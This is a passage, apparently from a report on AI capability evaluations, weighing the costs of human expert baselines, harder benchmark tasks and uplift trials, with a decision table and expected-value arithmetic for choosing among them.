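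This is a good reason to collect some unaided baselines early and keep the questions private. If 12 supervised experts each spent half an hour on each of 156 unpublished questions, the work would take 936 hours and cost about $37,000 at $40 an hour. Evaluators could then use the questions a few at a time over several years, though some would become obsolete as laboratory methods change.

### Baselines, harder tasks or uplift trials

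The money for a baseline could instead pay for harder tasks or for a trial of what people can do with a model. The argument for a baseline is that it is cheap and can be reused for many models. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on ABC-Bench, which brings the cost of its experts to $850 per model.

The argument for harder tasks is that recruiting more experts doesn't help once a model is far ahead of them. But new tasks take time to make. Each TasteVal task took about 30 hours to design and build, and each PaperBench marking guide took several weeks and the help of one of the paper's authors. A harder test also needs a new human baseline, because without one nobody can interpret its scores, as happened with FrontierScience.

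Uplift trials are the most justified option when a decision depends on what people could do with a model, because neither kind of benchmark measures that. They are also by far the most expensive. Paying participants for a trial as long as Active Site's could cost nearly a hundred times as much as a baseline the size of ABC-Bench's. But more baselines wouldn't have revealed that novices ruin experiments by ordering the wrong materials.

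A sensible rule is to start with a pilot of about ten experts and let the result decide what to buy next.

| Result of the pilot | What to pay for next |
|---|---|
| The model is far behind the experts | Nothing yet; test the next model against the same baseline |
| The result is too close to call, and the decision depends on it | More experts on the same tasks |
| The model is far ahead, and the question is how much more it can do | Harder tasks, with a small new baseline |
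| The model is far ahead, and the question is what people can do with it | An uplift trial |

How many more experts to hire should depend on how likely they are to change the decision and how much harm or expense a wrong decision would cause. Suppose a developer will add safeguards that cost $1 million if a model matches experts, and the pilot can't settle whether it does. If hiring 49 more experts has a 5% chance of showing that the safeguards are unnecessary, the expected saving is $50,000, and the experts cost $9,800. If the pilot already shows a lead of 0.80, that chance is close to zero and the $9,800 is wasted. Mistakenly releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause a much larger loss, so even an expensive trial with a small chance of preventing that mistake can be worthwhile.
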